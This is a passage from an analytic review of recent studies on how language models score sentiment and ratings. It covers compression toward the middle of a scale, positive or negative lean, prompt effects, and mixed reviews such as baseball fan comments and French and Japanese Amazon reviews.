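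None of the five prompted models matched the symmetrical, two-peaked spread of scores that people's choices on the immigration answers produced. Agreement between the models' direct scores was moderate at best, even within a family, so two models with the same name but different sizes may use the scale quite differently.

Some of the measured error comes from the human targets. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers whose order Qwen and the targets strongly disagreed on. Four annotators, who did not know which order came from which source, sided with Qwen in 41 pairs and with the targets in one, and reached no clear decision in the other 18. Two of the annotators were co-authors of the paper, and these pairs were the most extreme disagreements, so the result is weak evidence about typical pairs.

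### The ends of the scale

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models avoid the highest and lowest scores. They used a screening test for cognitive impairment in which a patient draws a clock face. Trained raters score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models received the scoring guide and 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

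GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, slightly more than a neural network trained on such images (91%). But it often scored drawings at the ends of the scale one point too close to the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Only 22 of those 100 got a 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

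Some of this compression is unavoidable at the ends of any scale, so the trained network is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 compressed the scale only slightly more than the network did. It scored 34% of the drawings too close to the middle, against 26% for the network, and the two models' slopes differed by only about 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognise an excellent drawing but tended not to give it the top score. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4. However, it gave a 5 to about the same share of the drawings that deserved a 5, so it may have failed to distinguish the two groups. The low scores are better evidence for their argument. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could distinguish these groups to some extent but used the 0 too rarely.

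They also tested two possible causes. The first was that the model had too little information about what each score looks like. Giving GPT-5 five example drawings per score raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst ones only from 35% to 41%. The second was that medical wording made the model's scoring cautious. Removing that wording lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5% and raised the average error from 0.67 to 0.82 points. In a second set of drawings, from Thailand, the scores also erred toward the middle of the scale.

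Models also compress the scale when they score text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five automatic judges' scores with human ratings of essays on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36% of the human ratings, but no more than 9.3% of any judge's scores for any trait. The slopes of the judges' scores against the human ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.54.

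Noise in the human ratings flattens these slopes, so judges shouldn't be expected to reach a slope of 1. When the study compared one human rater with another, the slopes were 0.44 to 0.54. The labels were less noisy because they combined two raters' scores, so a judge as reliable as one person should have had a slope above 0.50. Most of the compression in the lowest-scoring cases therefore came from the judges.

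Some models don't avoid the ends of the scale. GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 79% of the answers in Kim and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o-mini's scores for the synthetic reviews described in the previous section had slopes above 1.

Two models can also fail in different ways on the same task. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 673 American adults rated short Instagram videos from 1 to 7 for qualities such as emotional impact and novelty. Two models then received each person's profile and tried to predict that person's ratings. This task is harder than scoring a text, but it still shows how the models use the scale.

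Qwen 3 Omni's predictions clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82, against 1.43 for people's ratings. Gemini 3 Flash scored too low, averaging 2.66 against people's 3.51, but it ranked the reactions better than Qwen did, with a correlation of 0.38 against 0.24. Adding a constant to the scores would correct Gemini's average but would not widen Qwen's narrow spread. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the clustering but lowered both models' scores further.

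Clustering at the midpoint can also look like leniency or harshness. The human average was 3.51, below the midpoint, so clustering at the midpoint raised Qwen's average to about 3.9. On videos with a human average above the midpoint, the same clustering would have made Qwen's average too low.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models on a 1-to-9 scale

The SemEval-2026 competition on graded sentiment, introduced earlier, allows a direct comparison between prompted and fine-tuned models. Each system had to predict two numbers from 1 to 9 for every opinion: *valence*, which is how positive it is, and *arousal*, which is how excited it is. Yu and colleagues measured both errors together:

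error = √[ (1/N) × Σ ( (predicted valence − target valence)² + (predicted arousal − target arousal)² ) ]

N is the number of opinions. The formula adds the two squared errors instead of averaging them, so the competition's figures are always at least as large as the error for valence (sentiment) alone. On the English laptop reviews in the test set, the network that Wu and colleagues trained had an error of 1.25 for valence and 0.75 for arousal, which combine to √(1.25² + 0.75²) = 1.46.

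In *ICT-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared their system with the organisers' reference results on all ten datasets. The table shows the combined error, so lower is better.

| | English restaurants | English laptops | Chinese finance | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no examples | 2.34 | 2.65 | 2.97 | 2.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one example | 2.15 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 1.87 |
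| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 2.64 | 2.81 | 1.47 | 2.19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, fine-tuned | 1.46 | 1.53 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Huang and colleagues' system | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 1.09 |

A single example cut the average error of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by about a fifth. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that prompted models are given too few of these raters' scores. The best results came from fine-tuning, but Qwen3 14B did worse on average after fine-tuning on thousands of examples than Kimi did with one. Huang and colleagues' system averages several networks of the kind Wu and colleagues trained.

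Prompted models did better in other parts of the competition, where systems also had to find the opinions in the text. The team that won those parts for English searched the training data for similar reviews and added them to the prompt for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table therefore partly compares using thousands of examples with using one.

Fine-tuned models also have trouble with the ends of the scale, as the café example from Wu and colleagues' network showed. On English restaurant reviews, that network's combined error was 2.43 for opinions with a valence below 3 and 1.09 for those at 7 or above.

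### When a favoured token looks like a positive lean

A model's preference for certain tokens can easily be mistaken for a judgment of the text. In an early example, *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to classify 10,000 snippets from film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". Half of the snippets were positive. The model classified all of those correctly but only 15% of the negative ones, so it called more than 90% of the snippets positive, which looks like extreme leniency.

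The authors then swapped the labels, so that the options were "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", and the model mostly answered "Negative". That ruled out leniency, but the model might have favoured whichever option came last. When they put option B first, the model still tended to choose B. When they replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", it classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones correctly. It called only about 40% of the snippets positive, so the apparent lean had reversed. The model is obsolete, but the order of the tests is still useful.

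Favoured digits could have the same effect on a numeric scale. A scorer that writes "8" too often will seem too favourable if 9 means very positive, and too harsh if 9 means very negative. Shrestha and colleagues checked for this by reversing the ends of their rating items, for example from "emotional–unemotional" to "unemotional–emotional". Gemini's ratings of the videos were still too low, so a tendency to write small numbers probably doesn't fully explain them.

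## Whether sentiment scorers lean positive or negative

Claims that language models score text too favourably usually rest on an average signed error above zero, but different patterns of error can produce the same average. In this invented example, three scorers rate the same five texts.

| Target | Constant shift | Exaggerated positives | Lifted negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
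| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean signed error | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

A plot of score against target shows which kind of positive lean a scorer has. Points on the diagonal are texts whose score equals the target. If the scorer shifts every score up by a constant amount, the points lie on a parallel line above the diagonal. If it exaggerates positive texts, the points follow the diagonal for negative texts and rise above it for positive ones, until the scores reach the top of the scale. If it scores negative texts too high, the points start above the diagonal on the left and meet it on the right.

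Scale compression means scoring negative texts too high and positive texts too low, so a scorer that only raises negative texts shows half of it. When a scorer does both, its average error can be positive or negative, depending on the texts.

The mix of texts also affects the other averages. Suppose a popular shop has 100 reviews, of which 50 have a target of 0.90, 30 have 0.70, 10 have 0.50, and 5 each have 0.30 and 0.10. The scorer with a constant shift still has an average error of +0.06, but the one that exaggerates positives averages +0.10 and the one that lifts negatives only +0.02. For an unpopular shop with the opposite mix, those last two averages are +0.02 and +0.11. Subtracting 0.06 from every score would correct only the scorer with the constant shift.

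The synthetic product reviews described earlier show two of these patterns. The drift was roughly constant in one set and grew with the target in the other two sets.

### Text that is too positive before anyone scores it

A model asked for a negative text may write one that is too mild, so even a perfect scorer would seem too favourable. In a small experiment in *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for stories with positive, neutral or negative endings, adding the word "very" to some requests. They scored the endings with VADER, the word list described in the first section. The scores skewed positive, even for negative endings, and rarely came near either end of the scale. Adding "very" made little difference.

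VADER isn't a language model, so its scores don't depend on how GPT-4o-mini uses the scale. At least part of the shift is therefore probably in the writing. But VADER can miss sentiment that a text only implies. In a sad ending such as "She still had the scarf he loved", the only word with a clear value is "loved", which is positive.

Other figures in the paper give some idea of how far VADER leans. On about 250,000 Yelp reviews written by people, VADER averaged 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a trained classifier averaged −0.02. On 4.4 million short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, VADER averaged 0.21 and the classifier 0.27. VADER scored higher than the classifier on the reviews but lower on the stories, so its own lean is unlikely to explain the whole shift in the story endings.

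GPT-4o-mini also had trouble writing sentences with a given sentiment score. When Masoudian and colleagues asked it to rewrite one sentence of a story to match a random target between −1 and 1, its mean absolute error was 0.44. If the targets were spread evenly across the scale, writing a neutral sentence every time would have given an error of about 0.50. The larger GPT-OSS 120B had an error of 0.30, and its errors grew steadily as the target became more negative.

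Some models write more positive text than others. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used VADER to score sentences written by people and by three models. The average score was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Google's Gemma, 0.160 for Meta's Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4o-mini, was far from the human average.

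### Lenient judging in other tasks

Models can also be lenient when people wrote the text, but the clearest examples come from tasks other than sentiment scoring. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and the dataset, 45% to 67% of the ratings were higher than the human assessors' and only 5% to 12% were lower. On average, the models rated passages 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessors did.

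Most of these errors raised irrelevant passages to the lower or middle levels, and few raised them to a 3. This resembles the lifted-negatives pattern. Part of it is unavoidable, since errors at the bottom of any scale can only go up, but the four models also differed in how often they overrated. When the only options were relevant and not relevant, Llama 3.2 3B overrated 19% of the passages in each dataset, while Gemma 3 4B overrated 38% in one and 45% in the other.

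Peer review gives a more extreme example. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) used models of the GPT-4o family to review papers submitted from 2018 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. With a neutral prompt, only 35 of about 27,000 reviews gave a score below the acceptance threshold, and the most common score was 8 out of 10, a clear accept. ICLR itself accepted about 32% of submissions in 2025, according to *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which also found that off-the-shelf models mostly gave research papers general praise.

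These scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Demetrio and colleagues inserted the word "negative" in two places, the reviews all recommended rejection, usually with a 4. The models could give low scores, but they did so almost only when asked for a negative review.

Neither result transfers directly to sentiment scoring. A peer reviewer has to find weaknesses not mentioned in the paper, and a relevance judge has to notice that an answer is missing. A sentiment scorer mostly has to recognise praise and complaints already in the text, so a model could fail at the first two tasks and still read an angry review correctly.

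### Baseball fans and their ratings

A large study of human-written comments found the opposite lean. In the spring of 2025, five Major League Baseball teams asked fans to rate their overall experience at a game from 0 to 10, then repeated each fan's rating and asked for the reason behind it. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, gave about 10,000 of the written answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked it to estimate each fan's rating from the text alone. The prompt contained no examples and no advice on weighing praise against criticism.

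All three authors work for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of text analysis and whose software produced the predictions. They present the gap between predictions and ratings as useful information rather than a fault, which is also the more convenient reading for the company. But the paper publishes the full prompt and the errors for every rating, so readers can judge much of this themselves.

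The predictions were too low by 0.96 points on average, and the mean absolute error was 1.29, so underestimates made up about 87% of the total absolute error. About two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the fan's rating. A follow-up study, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), found that 86% of the misses larger than one point were underestimates.

Hong and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, and the average error was −0.96 each time. Any two runs agreed exactly on 87% of the comments and to within one point on 99.9%. This rules out random variation between runs as the cause of this error. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the predictions measure the right thing, because a scorer can repeat the same mistake reliably.

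The error also varied along the scale. It was +1.20 for fans who gave 0 to 2, −1.23 for those who gave 3 to 6, −1.64 for those who gave 7 or 8, and −0.76 for those who gave 9 or 10. The published errors for single ratings give these average predictions:

| Fan's rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.5 |

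The average prediction is above the actual rating at the low end of the scale, matches it near 3, falls about two points below it at 6, and is within half a point of it at 10. The average prediction rises by only 1.7 points between ratings of 1 and 6, then by 5.5 points between 6 and 10.

Hong and colleagues describe the result as compression and link it to models' tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. That explanation fits the lowest ratings but not the highest, since GPT-4.1 predicted exactly 10 for 62% of the fans who gave a 10. The main feature of the curve is that fans who had fairly good days received predicted ratings that would suit bad days.

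### Why the predictions were too low

The authors' explanation is that a rating sums up the whole day, and perhaps years of loyalty to the team, while a comment covers whatever seemed worth mentioning, which is more often a problem, such as a long queue, than something good, such as a comfortable seat. For example, GPT-4.1 predicted a 5 for a fan who gave a 10 and wrote that everything was great but called the $40 parking a rip-off.

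As instructed, GPT-4.1 also labeled how clearly each comment pointed to a rating, and these labels fit this account. Its average error was −0.55 when it labeled the evidence clear and −1.56 when it labeled the evidence mixed or limited. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4.1 simply gave too much weight to complaints, because the weighting matters only in mixed comments.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge this second explanation, but their study can't distinguish it from the first because no human readers guessed the ratings from the comments. If readers had guessed a 9 for the parking complaint, the model would be at fault, but if they had guessed a 5, as the model did, the problem would be the assumption that a comment reveals its author's rating.

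In *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026) had GPT-4 guess the star ratings of 28,900 product reviews from their text. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.76 with the real ratings. GPT-4 got 37% of the ratings wrong and missed about 5% by two stars or more. The researchers then took 400 of the reviews and asked 1,063 people to guess the rating of one review each.

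People tended to misjudge the same reviews as GPT-4. For each additional star of error by the model, the readers' error was about 0.4 stars larger. Evidently, no one can tell from some reviews how satisfied the writer was, which supports the first explanation. However, Winter and colleagues recorded only the size of each error, not its direction. If the model guessed too low and a reader guessed too high by a similar amount, their errors would count as similar, so the result doesn't show whether people also lean negative.

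Some evidence also suggests that models give complaints too much weight, at least in French. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini misread positive French reviews as negative seven to ten times as often as they misread negative ones as positive, according to *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026).

Star ratings are not always more favourable than the review text. In *Fault of Our Stars*, Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026) compared the stars on 16,156 reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions with a trained classifier's classification of the text. They sorted both into negative, neutral and positive, and found a mismatch in 18.6% of the reviews. The stars were more favourable than the text in 52.5% of the mismatches and less favourable in 47.4%. The most common mismatch was a positive text with three stars, and it made up a larger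 share among experienced reviewers than among novices.

The size of that mismatch is uncertain. The classifier was right on only 83% of 300 reviews that the team had labelled by hand, and nobody checked the mismatches. A classifier that is wrong 17% of the time would produce almost as many mismatches even if every rating fitted its text. An older study with a similar title, *Fault in your stars* (2017), avoided this problem by having people rate reviews of Android apps without seeing the stars, and also found that mismatches were fairly common.

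If tourists' ratings are higher than their texts suggest about as often as they are lower, the gap in the baseball study may be partly due to its setting. Fans who attend a game often support one of the teams, and the survey asked them to justify a number. GPT-4.1 also lacked the information that 49% of the fans gave a 9 or a 10. Without it, a reader might well score a mild complaint as a 6.

### How noisy ratings create part of the pattern

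Besides the habits of the fans and the model, mismatches between comments and ratings cause errors in the lowest and highest groups. Some people give a 2 for reasons they leave out of their comment, or choose the wrong number by accident. Their comments resemble those of people who gave a 4 or a 5, so even the best possible prediction will be too high. The reverse happens at the top of the scale. Sorting comments by the fan's rating groups these cases together, so the lowest group shows a positive error and the highest group a negative one, even if the predictor has no bias.

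A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. If the relationship is a straight line, an unbiased predictor's average prediction for fans who gave the rating *t* is

7.68 + *r*² × (*t* − 7.68)

where 7.68 is the average rating and *r* is the correlation between predictions and ratings. GPT-4.1 reached a correlation of 0.82, so *r*² is about 0.67, and the average prediction moves a third of the way from the fan's rating towards 7.68. The last column applies this formula to the average rating in each group.

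| Fan's rating | Comments | Error of GPT-4.1 | Error of an unbiased predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 714 | +1.20 | +2.2 |
| 3–6 | 1,736 | −1.23 | +0.9 |
| 7–8 | 3,027 | −1.64 | 0.0 |
| 9–10 | 4,951 | −0.76 | −0.7 |

Noise of this kind could account for all of the overestimate in the lowest group and nearly all of the underestimate in the highest, so the +1.20 is poor evidence that GPT-4.1 scores unhappy fans too high. Noise can't explain the overall error of −0.96 or the errors in the two middle groups, where an unbiased predictor would be about right or too high. The last column is only approximate because the real relationship isn't a straight line, but the gap in the middle groups is far too large for that to matter.

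Grouping the comments by prediction instead of by rating avoids the problem, because the comments an unbiased predictor scores as 6 should have an average rating of 6. The fans' average rating was 9.9 for comments GPT-4.1 predicted as a 10 and 7.4 for those it predicted as a 6, so its top scores were accurate, but its middling ones were more than a point too low on average.

The same caution applies to Winter and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's errors were largest on one-star reviews. Their regression implies errors of roughly +0.7 stars for one-star reviews of practical products and −0.4 for five-star ones. Any predictor using only the text would produce some of this apparent compression toward the middle of the scale.

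### What the sign depends on

The direction of the bias also varies between studies in which a model wrote the text. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write survey answers to match a given rating and then rate those answers. Its ratings were on average 0.23 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5. Its errors varied little, and GPT-4o's errors varied about as little when it rated Claude's answers, so the low variation was not specific to a model rating its own text.

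The table converts the average errors to a scale from 0 to 1. It includes the synthetic product reviews and the student survey from earlier sections.

| Text | Target | Scorer | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews by GPT-4o-mini | Score set before writing | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | +0.03 to +0.09 |
| Survey answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rating set before writing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 |
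| Comments by baseball fans | Author's own rating | GPT-4.1 | −0.10 |
| Survey answers by students | Average of three readers | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | 0.00 to +0.01 |

These studies differ in several ways. The model-written texts have targets set in advance and the human-written ones have ratings, so the table can't show whether the writer or the kind of target matters more. Studies that change one thing at a time are more informative, but most of them concern other tasks.

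Models seem to lean less when their scores are compared with other readers' ratings than with the author's own. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared five models' ratings of 213 news headlines with the average ratings of eight people, on a scale from 1 to 6. They found no significant lean in either direction, but the estimate was imprecise, so some of the models may still lean moderately.

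Lu and colleagues found a negative lean when they made the models choose between positive and negative. The models treated 25% of headlines as positive, down from 40% on the graded scale, even with neutral answer labels (the letters K and L). When asked whether a headline was negative, with "yes" and "no" as the options, the models tended to answer "no", which raised the share treated as positive to 59%. The lean depended on the answer options, as in Papadatos and Freedman's test with film reviews, so it is weak evidence about a lean in scores.

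Whether a model scores text higher or lower than human raters do can depend on who wrote it. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated teaching assistants' written feedback lower than human raters did, and model-written feedback higher. The ratings were of quality rather than sentiment. The model had also generated the model-written feedback itself, so the result may reflect self-preference more than a general tendency to favor machine-written text.

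The lean also depends on which model does the scoring. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. A model is optimistic if its two answers are lopsided in favour of success, whatever the true odds. Fourteen of the models were optimistic, and the pessimistic ones were all among Anthropic's most capable models.

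Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training determined the direction of the bias and pushed different model families in opposite directions. Forecasting a venture differs from scoring a review, but if sentiment scores respond to training similarly, a lean measured in one model could reverse in another developer's model or in the next version of the same one.

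## Reviews that contain both praise and criticism

*Mixed* text contains both praise and criticism, and *neutral* text contains neither. *Ambiguous* text supports more than one reading. A scorer could reasonably give 0.50 to each of these invented comments about a kettle:

| | Comment |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Holds 1.5 litres. Comes with a UK plug." |
| Mixed | "Boils in no time, but the handle gets too hot to hold." |
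| Ambiguous | "I have never owned a kettle like it." |

The 0.50 score means something different for each comment. The neutral comment expresses no sentiment. In the mixed one, the praise and the complaint roughly cancel out. Half the readers of the ambiguous one might score it 0.90 and the other half 0.10, and hardly anyone would choose 0.50.

More context usually settles whether an ambiguous text is positive or negative, but it doesn't settle a mixed one, because the text still contains both praise and criticism. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) had 29 students judge single words and then the same words in sentences. Students who had called a word both positive and negative on its own called it both in a sentence only 14% of the time. They called it positive 39% of the time, negative 35% of the time, and neither in the few remaining cases.

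A single reader can find mixed sentiment in a text, even without disagreement between readers. Öhman and Mohammad also examined a large set of Reddit comments and found that when one person chose several emotions for a comment, 16% of the time they chose both positive and negative ones.

Many scales give mixed and neutral text the same score. *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025) gives a five-point scoring guide for Amazon reviews in which a 3 means that the review "is mixed with equal positive and negative sentiments; uses neutral language". A review that strongly praises the screen and strongly criticizes the battery is mixed, but its language isn't neutral. A single sentiment score can't record praise and criticism separately. Using two scores, as psychologists sometimes do when measuring feelings, would distinguish mixed reviews from neutral ones.

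Training data for mixed sentiment is also scarce. Liskowski and Jankowski (2026), in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, combined 17 public datasets that label opinions about particular features, such as battery life. The combined data had about 64,000 positive labels, 35,000 negative, 21,000 neutral and only 720 mixed. Most of the 720 came from merging copies of the same text that had conflicting labels. The researchers then asked a language model to write new examples expressing mixed feelings about a single feature, but it often wrote texts that praised one feature and criticised another. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt solved the problem.

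### Three rules for one review

Even when readers agree on every point in a mixed review, they can disagree on its score. Here is an invented example:

> This blender is quiet, easy to clean and good-looking enough to leave on the counter. On the second day the lid came off and sprayed hot soup over my arm. I'd still buy it again.

Suppose everyone gives the noise 0.80, the cleaning 0.75, the looks 0.70, the lid 0.15 and the closing verdict 0.80. Three reasonable rules give three scores:

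| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four points | (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.15) / 4 | 0.60 |
| Follow the verdict | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Give the worst point half the weight | 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.45 |

(The 0.75 in the last row is the average of the three favourable points.)

A company that wants to predict repeat purchases would probably follow the verdict, while its product-safety team would care most about the lid. Whether a score for this review is an error therefore depends on the rule used. A score of 0.60 is exactly right under the averaging rule, 0.20 too low under the verdict rule and 0.15 too high under the worst-point rule.

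The average also depends on what counts as one point. If the whole first sentence counts as one favourable point worth 0.75, the average falls to (0.75 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.45, the same score as under the worst-point rule.

In Öhman and Mohammad's study of tweets, the emotions in a mixed text were a poor guide to its overall sentiment. People had labelled each tweet's emotions and separately rated its sentiment. The researchers then predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative from the emotion labels alone, by averaging the sentiment that usually goes with each label. Among tweets rated clearly positive or negative, this method was wrong for 34% of those with conflicting emotions, such as joy and anger, but only 3% of the others. Tweets with conflicting emotions made up 9% of the clearly rated tweets but 55% of the errors.

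A second method learned the usual sentiment of each exact combination of labels, and it did about as badly. Knowing that a tweet contains joy and anger doesn't show which emotion dominates, but the wording can, as it does in the paper's example: "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home". Neither method used the wording, so these error rates don't apply to language models, which read the whole text.

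Readers usually judge mixed text as positive or negative overall. Only 38% of the tweets with conflicting emotions were labeled "neutral or mixed" for sentiment, though this was higher than the 16% for other tweets. Because the label combines neutral and mixed tweets, it is unclear how many of the 38% were mixed.

Anyone can inspect VADER's weighting rule for "but", described in the first section. A prompted language model has no such visible rule, and the prompt often doesn't supply one. The five-point guide for Amazon reviews helps somewhat by giving a 4 to a generally positive review with minor criticisms, but it leaves unclear whether hot soup on an arm counts as minor.

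### Adding a weighting rule to the prompt

Hong and colleagues' baseball study, which produced scores about one point too low, used a prompt with no instructions for mixed comments. *The signal is the ceiling*, by the same three authors, tested whether adding some would help. The new prompt told the model to rely on the fan's overall verdict if the comment contained one, and otherwise to weigh the positives against the negatives. It also warned against lowering the score too much for a minor complaint in an otherwise strongly positive comment.

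They ran the new prompt on about 10,000 comments with three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5.2. They ran the old prompt only with GPT-4.1, so the two prompts can be compared only on that model. The table shows the share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating.

| Fan's rating | GPT-4.1, old prompt | GPT-4.1, new prompt | GPT-4.1-mini, new prompt | GPT-5.2, new prompt |
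|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 32% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 68% | 77% | 53% |
| 6 | 34% | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| 8 | 58% | 60% | 57% | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 77% | 91% |
| All ratings | 67% | 69% | 61% | 67% |
| Mean signed error | −0.96 | −0.83 | −1.18 | −1.09 |

All four set-ups scored the comments too low on average and did badly on fans who gave a 6. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 was within one point for 93% of the fans who gave a 10 but only 34% of those who gave a 6.

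The new instructions had a small effect. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same prediction with both prompts for 79% of the comments, compared with 87% across two runs of the old prompt.

The authors argue that the new prompt corrected a bias in how the model weighs complaints. The table fits a simpler explanation, that the new prompt raised all scores a little. That would improve predictions for satisfied fans, which were too low, and worsen those for the least satisfied, which were already too high, and the table shows both changes. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 had roughly the opposite effect, improving results for fans who gave 0 to 2 and worsening them for most others.

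The authors also sorted the comments by whether they contained words from a list of positive and negative keywords. These results are for GPT-4.1 with the new prompt:

| Keywords in the comment | Comments | Within one point | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 86% | 0.69 |
| Positive and negative | 767 | 68% | 1.20 |
| None | 4,189 | 58% | 1.58 |
| Negative only | 801 | 44% | 2.06 |

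Scores were about as accurate for comments with both positive and negative keywords as for the average comment, and much more accurate than for comments with only negative keywords. This suggests that mixed wording was not the main difficulty. One possible reason is that a comment with both kinds of keyword at least mentions something good, while some fans who enjoyed the day wrote only about what went wrong. But keywords are a crude measure, because 42% of the comments contained none and a fan can praise a game without using any word on the list.

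The results by keyword group are also evidence against the authors' explanation of the new prompt. A warning about minor complaints should help most in comments that contain both praise and complaints, but the share within one point in that group was 68% with both the old and new prompts. The largest gains, of about three points, came in comments with only positive keywords and in those with none. The authors say a bias against negative wording can distort the score most in these groups, but comments with only positive keywords should contain little negative wording.

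The old prompt also included instructions to use only evidence in the text and to give no rating if there was too little. The new prompt omitted both instructions and added a request for an explanation of the score. The model gave the explanation after the score, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it.

### French reviews with a "but"

*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, mentioned in the previous section, offers more direct evidence that complaints can outweigh praise. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In each language, half the reviews had four or five stars and half had one or two.

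| | French: positive read as negative | French: negative read as positive | Japanese: positive read as negative | Japanese: negative read as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 2 | 11 | 8 |

Each count is out of 250. All three models classified about 95% to 97% of reviews correctly in both languages, so the lopsided French results come from a few dozen errors. The models also agreed on more than 98% of reviews, which suggests that they often got the same ones wrong, so their results are closer to one finding than to three independent ones.

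The researchers read the positive French reviews that the models had classified as negative. Depending on the model, 67% to 79% of these reviews contained words such as "mais" (but), "problème" (problem) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). The customers were satisfied overall but mentioned a specific fault. The researchers conclude that the models gave explicit negative words too much weight.

The study doesn't include the comparison needed to support that conclusion. "Mais" is one of the most common words in French, and many of the positive reviews that the models classified correctly probably contain it too. If half of them did, a rate of 67% among the errors would be much weaker evidence than if only a tenth did. The percentages are also based on only 14 to 21 reviews per model.

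Many unhappy Japanese customers began politely, with phrases meaning "I liked it, but" or "the design is good, but". These openings seem to be why mDeBERTa, a much smaller neural network, classified 39 of the 250 negative reviews as positive. The three large models classified 82% to 85% of those 39 correctly. A model that gives complaints more weight than praise would classify such reviews correctly but would misclassify a French review in which a satisfied customer adds a complaint after "but". This weighting could therefore explain both results, although the study didn't test it.

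The study left out three-star reviews, which are probably the most mixed, so it may understate how often the models misjudge mixed text. It also required a one-word answer. A model that would have scored a review 0.45 had to label it negative, which counted as a complete error if the customer gave four stars. Lu and colleagues found that models rated headlines more negatively when forced to choose between two labels than when using a scale, so the French lean might be smaller in numeric scores.

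### Why people and models disagree about film reviews

Two studies of short extracts from film reviews looked at individual disagreements. Both used text that Pang and Lee collected from Rotten Tomatoes, but with different targets.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had a range of recent models label the extracts as positive or negative. The models matched the dataset's labels 92% to 95% of the time. The researchers found that most of the mismatched extracts contained both praise and criticism. One example is "light, cute and forgettable", which the dataset labels positive. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, the most accurate model, labelled it negative, with the explanation that "forgettable" outweighed the mild praise.

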